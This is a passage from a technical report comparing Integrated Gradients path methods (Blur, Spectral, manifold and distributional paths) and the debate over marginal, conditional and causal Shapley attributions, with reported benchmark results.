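Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually removes the blur. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it, weighted towards the nearest. A pixel's brightness along the path therefore depends on its neighbours' final brightness as well as its own. The credits add up to the model's output at the photograph minus its output at the blurred copy.

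The blur uses only the pixels' positions. Suppose we shuffle the pixels of every photograph and let the classifier undo the shuffle, as before. The straight line's credits stay the same, but Blur's credits change because the blur now mixes pixels that used to be far apart.

Starting from a blurred image also lets black pixels receive credit, which they can't with a black baseline. On the blur path, a black pixel in the middle of a white ring starts grey, brightens while the blur is about as wide as the ring, and then darkens to black. Because of such reversals, the path isn't monotone, so the guarantees about the sign of the credits no longer apply.

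*Strengthening Interpretability* compared Blur with the straight line on ten ImageNet classifiers. Blur had the better insertion score on only four, though by wide margins, such as 0.430 against 0.184 on ResNet101V2. It did better on nine of the ten when measured by accuracy information curves. Those curves use photographs that go from blurred to sharp, much like the images on Blur's path, so the test may favour it. The study also found that the images on the blur path hardly change until about the last 10% of the steps, so most of the gradients come from images almost as blurred as the first.

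### The strongest patterns first

Spectral Integrated Gradients, from Kim and colleagues, uses the singular value decomposition described earlier, which splits the difference between photograph and baseline into patterns of decreasing strength σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Instead of bringing them all in at one rate, the spectral path gives each pattern its own window:

sᵢ = (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁)

eᵢ = sᵢ + ω

Pattern i is absent until α reaches sᵢ, then grows steadily and is complete at eᵢ. The overlap parameter ω, which lies between 0 and 1, is the length of every window. Kim and colleagues set it to 0.4, which gives these windows:

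| Strength relative to the strongest pattern | Starts at α = | Complete at α = | Share present at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 100% |
| 1/2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 1/10 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0% |
| Close to 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0% |

If ω is 1, every window runs from 0 to 1 and the path is the straight line. As ω approaches 0, each pattern switches on almost instantly, strongest first. Stopping after the first k patterns then gives the closest approximation to the full difference that k patterns can provide. Kim and colleagues point out that this property justifies the order of the patterns but doesn't guarantee that the credits describe the model faithfully.

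A picture of four pixels shows how the path ties them together. Suppose the two pixels in the top row and the one at the bottom left have brightness 0.8, the one at the bottom right is black, and the baseline is black. The picture has two patterns, and the weaker has 38% of the strength of the stronger, so its window runs from 0.37 to 0.77. At α = 0.4, the pixels have these values:

| Pixel | Photograph | Straight line at α = 0.4 | Spectral path at α = 0.4 |
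|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Top right | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Bottom left | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The black pixel brightens and then darkens again, and the top left pixel overshoots its final value. The two pixels in the top row start and finish at the same brightness but differ along the way. If the model multiplies these two, the straight line gives each a credit of 0.32, while the spectral path gives about 0.18 to the left one and 0.46 to the right one. The spectral path therefore violates symmetry preservation, the axiom behind the straight line. Kim and colleagues prove a different kind of symmetry, in which the map rotates or reflects with the image if rotating or reflecting a whole image never changes the classifier's output.

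Spectral also uses less information about position than Blur. Shuffling the rows of a picture shuffles the rows of its patterns in the same way but doesn't change the patterns' strengths, so each pixel would keep its credit when it moved. The path groups pixels whose rows and columns have similar profiles, whether or not the pixels are neighbours.

### Through a generative model

Unlike Blur and Spectral, several other methods learn from a collection of photographs to keep the images on the path realistic. One reason to want realistic images comes from Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2023), who found in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient Based Explanations* that maps look more meaningful to people when they line up with the directions in which real images vary. They tested this on image collections that included chest X-rays and retinal photographs. However, a map can look meaningful and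 still misdescribe the model.

Most of these methods use a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers, called its latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. A small change to one number in the code usually changes many related pixels together.

Enhanced Integrated Gradients, a 2020 method first used on genetic data, draws a straight line between the baseline's code and the photograph's code and decodes the points along it. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, replace this line with the curve z(t) that has the smallest length

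L = ∫₀¹ ‖J(z(t)) z'(t)‖ dt

Here J describes how each pixel of the decoded image responds to each number in the code, so L is the total distance the image travels in pixel values. The geodesic method in the previous section measured changes in the classifier's output, but L does not depend on the classifier. If the path could pass through any image, the shortest route would be a straight line. The path bends only because it has to stay among the images the decoder can produce.

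Zaher and colleagues object that the straight line scales all pixels alike, which they say "implies a complete independence amongst pixels". In their dog example, the pixels around the nose appear first on their curved path, and the classifier's score rises gradually instead of jumping early and then levelling off. Their maps also changed less when they altered pet photographs slightly, by at most 0.17, compared with 0.87 for the straight line. The error in predicting the effect of removing parts of the image fell from 7.65 to 1.86.

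They also attacked the maps by altering photographs imperceptibly so that the straight-line map resembled the map of another image. With ResNet18 on pets, the similarity between the maps before and after the attack was 0.91 for their method and 0.48 for the straight line. Since they designed the attack against the straight line, any other path had an advantage.

Their set-up also suited their method in two ways. They trained the classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstructions, so the images on the path resembled the classifiers' training data. Most people who want an explanation have a classifier trained on ordinary photographs. Zaher and colleagues also had to add plain black and plain white images to the autoencoder's training data, because otherwise it couldn't reproduce those baselines. So the path still starts at an image that looks nothing like a pet or a flower.

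*Denoising Diffusion Path* (2024) pursues the same goal with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in small steps. It argues that images on existing paths often drift away from the training data, and that this makes the credits noisier.

The maps of models A and B would differ even if a perfect generative model kept every image on the path realistic, because each gradient would still measure the effect of changing one pixel alone. The example with the baseline (0.5, 0.5) showed this difference on a path where every image was realistic.

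### Ten methods compared

Kim and colleagues' Spectral paper compared ten methods on three datasets (ImageNet, pets and flowers), with three classifiers for each. Two of the methods have not yet been described in this report. Salient Manipulation Path searches for a path that concentrates the credit on a few pixels, and Adversarial Gradient Integration follows steep gradients from images altered to fool the classifier. The table gives DiffID for two of the nine combinations of dataset and classifier, and the average over all nine.

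| Method | Starting image | ImageNet, ResNet18 | Flowers, VGG16 | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | Black | 0.342 | 0.322 | 0.41 |
| Blur | Blurred copy | 0.312 | 0.312 | 0.39 |
| Salient Manipulation Path | Blurred copy when adding pixels | 0.288 | 0.287 | 0.35 |
| Guided | Black | 0.251 | 0.259 | 0.30 |
| Straight line | Black | 0.159 | 0.318 | 0.29 |
| Manifold | Black | 0.160 | 0.308 | 0.28 |
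| Enhanced | Black | 0.150 | 0.322 | 0.28 |
| IG² | Altered photograph | 0.182 | 0.219 | 0.28 |
| Adversarial Gradient Integration | Altered photograph | 0.164 | 0.141 | 0.21 |
| Gradient times pixel value | None | 0.104 | 0.278 | 0.21 |

The two latent-space paths did no better than the straight line, while the two paths that introduce broad structure before detail came first and second on average. In this comparison, keeping the path near the data didn't help, but the order in which it added parts of the image often did. The benefit varied with the images. On flowers with VGG16, Spectral was barely ahead of the straight line, and on flowers with ResNet18 it came third, behind Salient Manipulation Path and Blur.

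The result for Manifold is weak evidence against geodesics, because Kim and colleagues used only two rounds of optimization to bend each path. The paths may have stayed close to the line Enhanced uses, which would explain why the two methods scored similarly.

Kim and colleagues were also testing their own method. They set ω to 0.4, which is close to the best value on these same datasets, but ran the other methods with their published or recommended settings. Spectral did well on their other tests too, including ROAD, where it came first with all three networks. The gain was much smaller on overlap with boxes drawn around the objects, where Spectral scored 0.508 with ResNet18 and the straight line scored 0.494.

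*Strengthening Interpretability* contradicts part of the ranking. Both studies measured insertion on ImageNet with VGG16 and Inception-v3. Kim and colleagues found Blur better than the straight line on both networks, while *Strengthening Interpretability* found it worse. Their scores are on very different scales, so details of how each study ran the test probably matter.

### Why order might help

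A coarse-to-fine order is not enough by itself. Kim and colleagues kept the same windows but replaced singular value decomposition with three standard ways of separating coarse structure from fine detail. The average DiffID fell from 0.405 to 0.351 with a Laplacian pyramid, which stores the detail lost at each level of blurring, to 0.335 with wavelets, and to 0.273 with a cosine transform, which sorts an image strictly by fineness. The last score is slightly below the straight line's 0.288. Patterns fitted to the individual photograph worked better than any of the three fixed sets.

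The amount of overlap also matters. On ImageNet with ResNet18, Spectral scored 0.342 at both ω = 0.4 and ω = 0.5, but only 0.230 at ω = 0.6. Kim and colleagues think the path had become too similar to the straight line. The formula may explain the sudden drop. When ω is at most 0.5, the strongest pattern is complete before the weakest ones begin. Above 0.5, they overlap, so fine texture enters while the main structure is still fading in.

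In text, strong and weak patterns don't correspond to broad structure and detail. Kim and colleagues applied the same method to text by treating a sentence's word embeddings as an image. A strict order lowered DiffID in three of four tests, and the scores approached those of the straight-line path as ω approached 1.

### How much comes from the baseline

Blur changes the baseline as well as the path, so its score can't show which change helped. Kim and colleagues partly separated the two by running three paths from three baselines, on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18:

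| Baseline | Straight line | Guided | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Mean colour | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 |
| Blurred copy | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 |

Spectral leads the straight line by 0.189 when both start from black, but by only 0.010 when both start from a blurred copy. The straight line from a blurred copy also nearly matches the 0.312 that Blur scored in the main comparison, although the two runs may have used different amounts of blur. A better baseline therefore provides most of the apparent benefit of a better path on these photographs.

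Kim and colleagues interpret the same numbers as evidence that Spectral is robust, since its score varies least between baselines. Both interpretations are consistent with how the path works. From a black baseline, Spectral first builds a rough version of the photograph and then adds detail, so the later part of its path resembles a path that starts from a blurred copy.

The choice of which output to explain matters about as much as the choice of path. When Kim and colleagues explained the logit instead of the probability, Spectral's DiffID fell by 0.129 on average, slightly more than its average lead over the straight-line path.

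### Guidance in the latent space

The latent-space paths in the ten-method comparison ignore the classifier. In *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), who also developed Spectral, combine a latent space with the guided method's rule of changing the values with the smallest gradients first. They argue that a guided step, which changes only some pixels, almost always leads away from realistic images. In the two-pixel data, brightening one pixel without darkening the other breaks the rule that they add up to 1.

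Their method works as follows:

1. Encode the baseline and the photograph.
2. Decode the current code and compute how the classifier's score responds to each number in it.
3. Select the numbers with the smallest responses, such as the lowest 10%, and move them towards their values in the photograph's code.
4. Decode again and credit each pixel with its gradient times its change in brightness.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

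An autoencoder reproduces images only approximately, so the decoded path would only start near the baseline and end near the photograph. The method therefore replaces both endpoints with the real images. The last step then restores all the detail the decoder lost, and a single gradient determines the attribution for all of it.

The combination beat the ordinary guided method in all nine pairings of dataset and network, by an average of 0.058 in DiffID. On ImageNet with ResNet18, the score rose from 0.254 to 0.271. The Enhanced method, which uses a latent space without guidance, scored below the straight-line path in all nine. A latent space therefore helped only when the classifier's gradients guided the path.

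These runs also roughly indicate the uncertainty in such comparisons. On ImageNet with ResNet18, the straight line scored 0.136 here but 0.159 in the team's paper on Spectral. In that paper, the straight line's score differs from those of the two latent-space paths by less than this gap of 0.023.

It's unclear whether more realistic images caused the improvement. The images on the new path stayed perceptually closer to the photograph than those on the guided path. But when Kim and colleagues tried four autoencoders on ImageNet with ResNet18, the one that reproduced photographs most accurately gave the worst maps, with a DiffID of 0.233 compared with 0.264 for the best. They suggest that it matters more whether the autoencoder's training images resemble the photographs being explained. Alternatively, changing pixels in coordinated groups may help even if the resulting images aren't especially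 realistic.

### Paths through distributions

In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) introduce Reveal-IG, which replaces each image on the path with a distribution of noisy images and attributes changes in the model's average output over that distribution. For photographs, each pixel's value follows a bell curve with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. At the start, every mean is 0, which represents average brightness, and every standard deviation is 1. By the end, the means equal the photograph's values and the standard deviations have fallen to 0.25. A pixel's credit is the sum of the contributions from the changes in its mean and standard deviation.

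The cloud treats pixels as statistically independent, because the noise in one pixel is unrelated to the noise in any other. For the model x₁x₂, the average output is therefore μ₁μ₂, and if the two means advance at the same rate, the credits are the same as on a straight line from the starting mean. If the noise had standard deviation σ in each pixel and correlation c between them, the average output would be μ₁μ₂ + cσ², and the credits would depend on how the pixels vary together. Murphy and Shrestha acknowledge that their clouds ignore such correlations.

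The method does make the credits less sensitive to single points on the path. In a model with two inputs, they placed a small bump in the output far from the point they wanted to explain and moved it around the baseline. The straight-line credits changed sharply when the bump crossed the line, whereas averaging over a cloud reduced the bump's effect.

They compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the ResNet-50 classifier. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score for two ways of ranking the pixels.

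| Method | Ranked by size of credit, ignoring sign | Ranked by positive credit only |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.080 | 0.076 |
| Guided | 0.133 | 0.104 |
| Blur | 0.199 | 0.085 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.196 | 0.234 |

Blur's advantage almost disappears when only positive credit counts. Even its advantage in the other column may come partly from the test, which replaces missing pixels with blurred ones. Reveal-IG matches Blur in one column and far exceeds it in the other without keeping related pixels together. As with stick-breaking, averaging over many images seems to provide much of the benefit that critics of the straight line expected from accounting for dependence between pixels.

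Reveal-IG takes about 1.1 seconds per photograph, compared with 0.165 seconds for the straight-line path. Its credits add up to the change in the average output, so they only approximately match the model's output for the photograph itself.

### Adding up credit by region

XRAI, a method from 2019, groups related pixels without changing the path. It divides the photograph into regions and adds up the pixel credits within each one.

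Adding up the attributions within each region makes the choice of path less important. For the model x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a black baseline, the path determines how the two pixels split the credit, but their shares always add up to 1. If both pixels lie in the same region, that region gets 1 on every path. The path can affect the regions' totals only through interactions between pixels in different regions.

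Adding up credit by region hides which pixels mattered, and positive and negative credits within a region can cancel. It can improve a map's results in localization tests, but part of that improvement comes from the map's shape. The tests compare maps with marked areas of the photograph, and a map made of whole regions resembles those areas more than a scatter of pixels does.

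## Whether credit should follow dependence in the data

The methods in the previous two sections mostly change which images the model receives. They still credit a pixel only for how the model responds when that pixel changes. Another possible remedy is to pass credit from one pixel to another that depends on it. Researchers disagree about whether an attribution method should do this, and have argued about it mainly for Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added.

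The argument is about how to fill in the features that are still missing at each stage. Marginal Shapley values fill them in without regard to the known features, while conditional Shapley values use values that fit the known ones. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the theory behind the software package SHAP called for conditional values, but the package computed marginal ones as an approximation because they are much easier to estimate.

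The model F = x₁ illustrates the difference when it has two features that are always equal, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. At (1, 1) the output is 1/2 above average. Marginal values assign all of that 1/2 to x₁, while conditional values assign 1/4 to each feature, because x₂ reveals x₁ and so learning either one first raises the expected output by the same amount.

### True to the model

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal answer. They distinguish a feature in the world, such as today's temperature, from the number that someone enters into a program. Entering a different number changes the program's output but not the weather or the other entries. To find out which entries caused the output, we should therefore vary each one without adjusting the others to match. This requires no knowledge of what causes what outside the computer. Integrated Gradients fits this view, since it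 does not use the data distribution and gives no credit to features the model doesn't use.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, add a practical concern about fairness. Conditional values may credit a feature that a model is forbidden to use and does not use, which could lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that the model uses it. To show this in practice, they trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements. The model used only three of them, but the conditional values credited the other seven as well.

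Conditional values also depend heavily on how researchers estimate them. If none of a patient's measurements exactly matches anyone else's in the data, any one of them identifies the patient. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, so averaging over all the orders gives every feature an equal share, whatever the model does. Treating nearby values as matches avoids this, but then the credits depend on how close values must be to count as matches. Photographs would have a similar problem, since a few exact pixel values often identify one.

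### True to the data

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, treat a missing feature as one whose value we don't know. The best guess at the model's output should then use all the information the known features contain about the missing ones. The conditional average does this and minimizes the expected squared error. They warn that assuming independence can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They also suggest reporting the total credit for each group of dependent features, much as XRAI does for regions of a photograph.

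Each group found its own approach more accurate in experiments, but these can't settle the dispute because each group measured accuracy against the answer its own approach is meant to give. Aas and colleagues used conditional Shapley values as the standard. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took the standard to be each coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is the marginal answer.

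*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) objects to both approaches because marginal values ignore the influence of one feature on another, and conditional values ignore the direction of that influence. Causal Shapley values fill in the missing features with the values they would be likely to take if someone set the known ones. For example, setting the season changes the likely temperature, but heating the air would not change the season.

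For example, suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, adding 100 rentals for each degree above a yearly average of 15°C. On a 13°C day it predicts 200 fewer rentals than average. If the average is 17°C in October and 5°C in December, 13°C is cold for October but warm for December. The table shows the resulting credits, including those from an "asymmetric" version that always adds causes before their effects.

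| Method | October, season | October, temperature | December, season | December, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | −200 | 0 | −200 |
| Causal | +100 | −300 | −500 | +300 |
| Asymmetric causal | +200 | −400 | −1,000 | +800 |

Heskes and colleagues found the same pattern in real rental data from Washington, D.C. They compared a day in October with a day in December, both at about 13°C. The marginal explanations for the two days were nearly identical, while the causal ones also credited the season and differed between the days. They argue that the causal explanations are closer to how people explain events, by comparing them with what is normal.

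The asymmetric version has a weakness. For the exclusive-or of two independent features, at an input where the output is 1, each feature normally gets a credit of 1/4. If we declare that one feature comes before the other, even though neither influences the other, the credits change to 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second.

Janzing and colleagues apply a theory of intervention to the program's input, while Heskes and colleagues apply the same theory to the world that produced that input.

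### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that both approaches are legitimate and that the choice depends on what the explanation is for. They support this with two experiments.

In the first case, a model predicted whether borrowers would default. Hypothetical applicants could reset up to ten features to their average values, starting with those that the explanation ranked highest. Predicted risk fell far more when applicants followed the marginal ranking than when they followed the conditional one, because the conditional ranking sometimes placed features that the model did not use near the top.

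The second experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was sparse, so it tended to use a few genes from each correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional values identified more of the 40 genes here because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out.

The gene experiment also suggests a simpler solution, which is to train a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. When Chen and colleagues did this, they found more of the right genes with marginal values too. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional values took six hours.

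I find the loan experiment less persuasive than the gene experiment because it changes only one entry in an applicant's file.

Marginal values describe exactly that situation. For a real applicant, paying off a debt would probably change several entries at once, and causal values might then be a better basis for advice.

Fairness audits also have more than one purpose. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality without body mass index. Conditional values still gave the index credit because it correlates with features the model did use, such as waist size. Sundararajan and Najmi would call this a false alarm, but Chen and colleagues point out that the same behaviour could expose a model that uses permitted features as stand-ins for a forbidden one.

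The question remains open. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional values as standard, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial and computes both kinds on US census data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023), by Michiels and others, tries to combine the two.

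### How causal integrated gradients works

Michiels and colleagues extend the true-to-the-data approach to Integrated Gradients. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each feature to the features it directly affects. The arrows must not form a loop.
2. For each feature that has causes in the graph, train a small surrogate model to predict it from them.
3. At each point on the straight line, split the feature's movement into the part that the surrogate predicts from the movement of its causes and the part left over.
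4. Multiply both parts by the classifier's gradient for that feature. The feature keeps the credit for the leftover part, and its causes get the credit for the rest.

The resulting credit for feature i is

Rᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂γᵢ)(∂γᵢ/∂α) dα + Σⱼ ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂γⱼ)(∂γⱼ/∂γᵢ)(dγᵢ/dα) dα

The first integral is the direct effect, in which ∂γᵢ/∂α is the speed of the leftover movement. The sum, over every feature j that i directly causes, is the indirect effect. The slope ∂γⱼ/∂γᵢ comes from the surrogate for j, and dγᵢ/dα is the full speed of feature i, xᵢ − x'ᵢ. By the chain rule, the two parts of each feature's movement add up to the whole, so completeness still holds.

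For the earlier function F = x₁, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives credits of (1, 0), even when x₂ causes x₁ and always equals it. In the causal version, the surrogate for x₁ is then x₂, which predicts all of x₁'s movement, so x₁ gets 0. The indirect effect of x₂ is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, so the credits are (0, 1).

This breaks the dummy axiom, since the model never reads x₂. Michiels and colleagues accept the violation in order to find causes, and say their method is not meant for debugging a model. Reporting the direct effects separately wouldn't fix the problem, because they are 0 for both features here and so don't show that the model reads x₁.

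The next table gives each feature's share of the credit for the same model under three explanations of why the features are equal. In the last column, the causal graph has no arrow between the features.

| Method | x₂ causes x₁ | x₁ causes x₂ | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, marginal Shapley | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Conditional Shapley | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
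| Causal Shapley | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Causal integrated gradients | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The formula passes credit back only one causal step. If x₃ causes x₂ and x₂ causes x₁, both deterministically, x₂ gets all the credit. Michiels and colleagues also offer a version that goes back two steps and gives all the credit to x₃ instead.

### The images stay the same

Causal integrated gradients takes the classifier's gradients at the same images as the ordinary method, so it doesn't avoid off-distribution images. The earlier models A = x₁ and B = x₁ + 8x₂(1 − x₁ − x₂), which agree whenever the two pixels add up to 1, show what this means. Suppose that x₂ causes x₁, so the surrogate for x₁ is 1 − x₂. At (0.75, 0.25), the credits are:

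| Baseline | Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Integrated Gradients | (0.75, 0) | (0, 0.75) |
| Black | Causal | (1, −0.25) | (0, 0.75) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | Integrated Gradients | (0.25, 0) | (−0.5, 0.75) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | Causal | (0, 0.25) | (0, 0.25) |

The maps agree only in the last row. Every image between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25) follows the rule, so the surrogate predicts all of x₁'s movement. The credit for x₂ then measures what happens when both pixels change together, which is the only change in the data. In this example, the maps agree only when the images are realistic and credit is passed on.

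### Experiments on synthetic and gene data

Michiels and colleagues first tested their method, causal integrated gradients, on random causal graphs with 100 to 1,000 features. They trained a linear model on each dataset and calculated how setting one feature would change the model's output once the effects spread through the graph. For features with no causes of their own, causal integrated gradients ranked these effects almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values came close but took much longer to compute, while Integrated Gradients and conditional Shapley values did considerably worse. But these effects include indirect ones, which Integrated Gradients is not designed to measure.

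The second experiment used simulated cells with about 2,400 genes after filtering. A neural network predicted how far each cell had developed, and the task was to find the transcription factors (genes that regulate other genes) that drove that development. Causal integrated gradients scored about 98 on a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. The best competitor was a Shapley method that groups correlated genes.

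The method had the simulation's true causal graph. To see how much this mattered, Michiels and colleagues damaged the part of the graph that contains the driving genes:

| Change to the arrows | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| True arrows removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| True arrows reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |

Extra arrows do little harm because the surrogate can learn that they carry no influence. Reversing an arrow is much more damaging, and the correct direction is hard to learn from correlations alone.

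The third experiment used real blood cells, some of them treated with interferon-β, a protein involved in immune responses. A network used the activity of 6,941 genes to predict which cells had been treated. Nobody knows the true causal graph, so Michiels and colleagues built one from a database of known gene regulation. Their method ranked the transcription factors that respond to interferon higher than Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP did, with an enrichment score two to three times as large.

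The method from Michiels and colleagues did worse than Integrated Gradients at ranking differentially expressed genes, whose activity differs between treated and untreated cells. Depending on the cell type, these made up 34% to 52% of its top ten genes, compared with 94% to 100% for Integrated Gradients. Michiels and colleagues explain that the genes whose activity changes most are usually effects of the response, while their method is meant to find its causes. This is plausible, but it also means that Integrated Gradients is the better choice for finding the clearest signs of treatment.

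Michiels and colleagues tested whether their method simply gives more credit to genes near the top of the graph it receives. They used the simulated cells, which all share one graph but go through different stages of development. Their method highlighted the right regulators for all six transitions between stages, while Integrated Gradients did so for none. Since the graph was the same throughout, it can't explain the results alone. However, their method was given causal information that Integrated Gradients lacked, and none of the experiments used images.

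### What a causal graph over pixels would need

Pixels rarely affect one another the way genes do. If we paint over one pixel in a photograph, its neighbours stay the same. Neighbouring pixels are similar because the same object, lighting and camera produced them. A correct causal graph would have arrows from those sources to the pixels and none between pixels. With no arrows between pixels, causal integrated gradients gives the same credits as Integrated Gradients.

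Causal Shapley values lead to the same conclusion. Heskes and colleagues let users group features that share a hidden common cause. Within such a group, setting one feature doesn't affect the others. If all the pixels belong to one such group, the causal values equal the marginal ones. For photographs, a strictly causal view therefore supports treating pixels separately.

To pass on credit, the graph would have to include the objects and lighting. That would require measuring them in every photograph and modelling how they produce each pixel. The arrows would also change between photographs, because a wheel covers different pixels each time. Credit would go to the wheel or the light rather than to pixels. That may be more useful, but the result would no longer be an attribution map.

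Arrows could instead describe only statistical dependence, for example with each pixel depending on those above it and to its left. Credit would then shift towards the top left corner, or towards the bottom right if the order were reversed. Such arrows can still help in special cases. In the earlier glare example, neither pixel causes the other, but an arrow from the glare-only pixel to the other changes the credits from (0.8, −0.3) to (0.5, 0), which removes the suppressor's credit.

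The surrogates would also need to be more complex. The ones in the experiments add up a separate contribution from each cause, so they can't represent a pixel whose brightness depends on a combination of other pixels, as it might at the corner of an object. Michiels and colleagues note that any differentiable surrogate would work. Size would be less of an obstacle if each pixel had only a few causes, since the gene graph was almost as large as a 100 by 100 image.

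Chen and colleagues suggest avoiding the dispute by describing the input with independent factors, for which marginal and conditional values agree. Whitening an image removes the correlations between its pixels, but other kinds of dependence can remain. The credits would also belong to the new factors, and converting them back to pixel credits would raise the original question.

### Whether earlier methods ignored dependence

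Michiels and colleagues write that no earlier modification of Integrated Gradients addresses dependence between features. This is true of Guided Integrated Gradients and IG², which they discuss, but they overlook paths built from generative models. Sarpong and Commey list such paths among the standard alternatives to the straight line.

The claim is too broad, because Enhanced Integrated Gradients (2020) and Manifold Integrated Gradients (2024) both use such paths to keep related pixels together.

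The latent-space methods change the images along the path but still credit each pixel for its own changes in value, so a pixel that the model ignores gets no credit. Causal integrated gradients keeps the straight path's images but passes credit from effects to their causes. The two approaches can be combined, and models A and B suggest a reason to do so.
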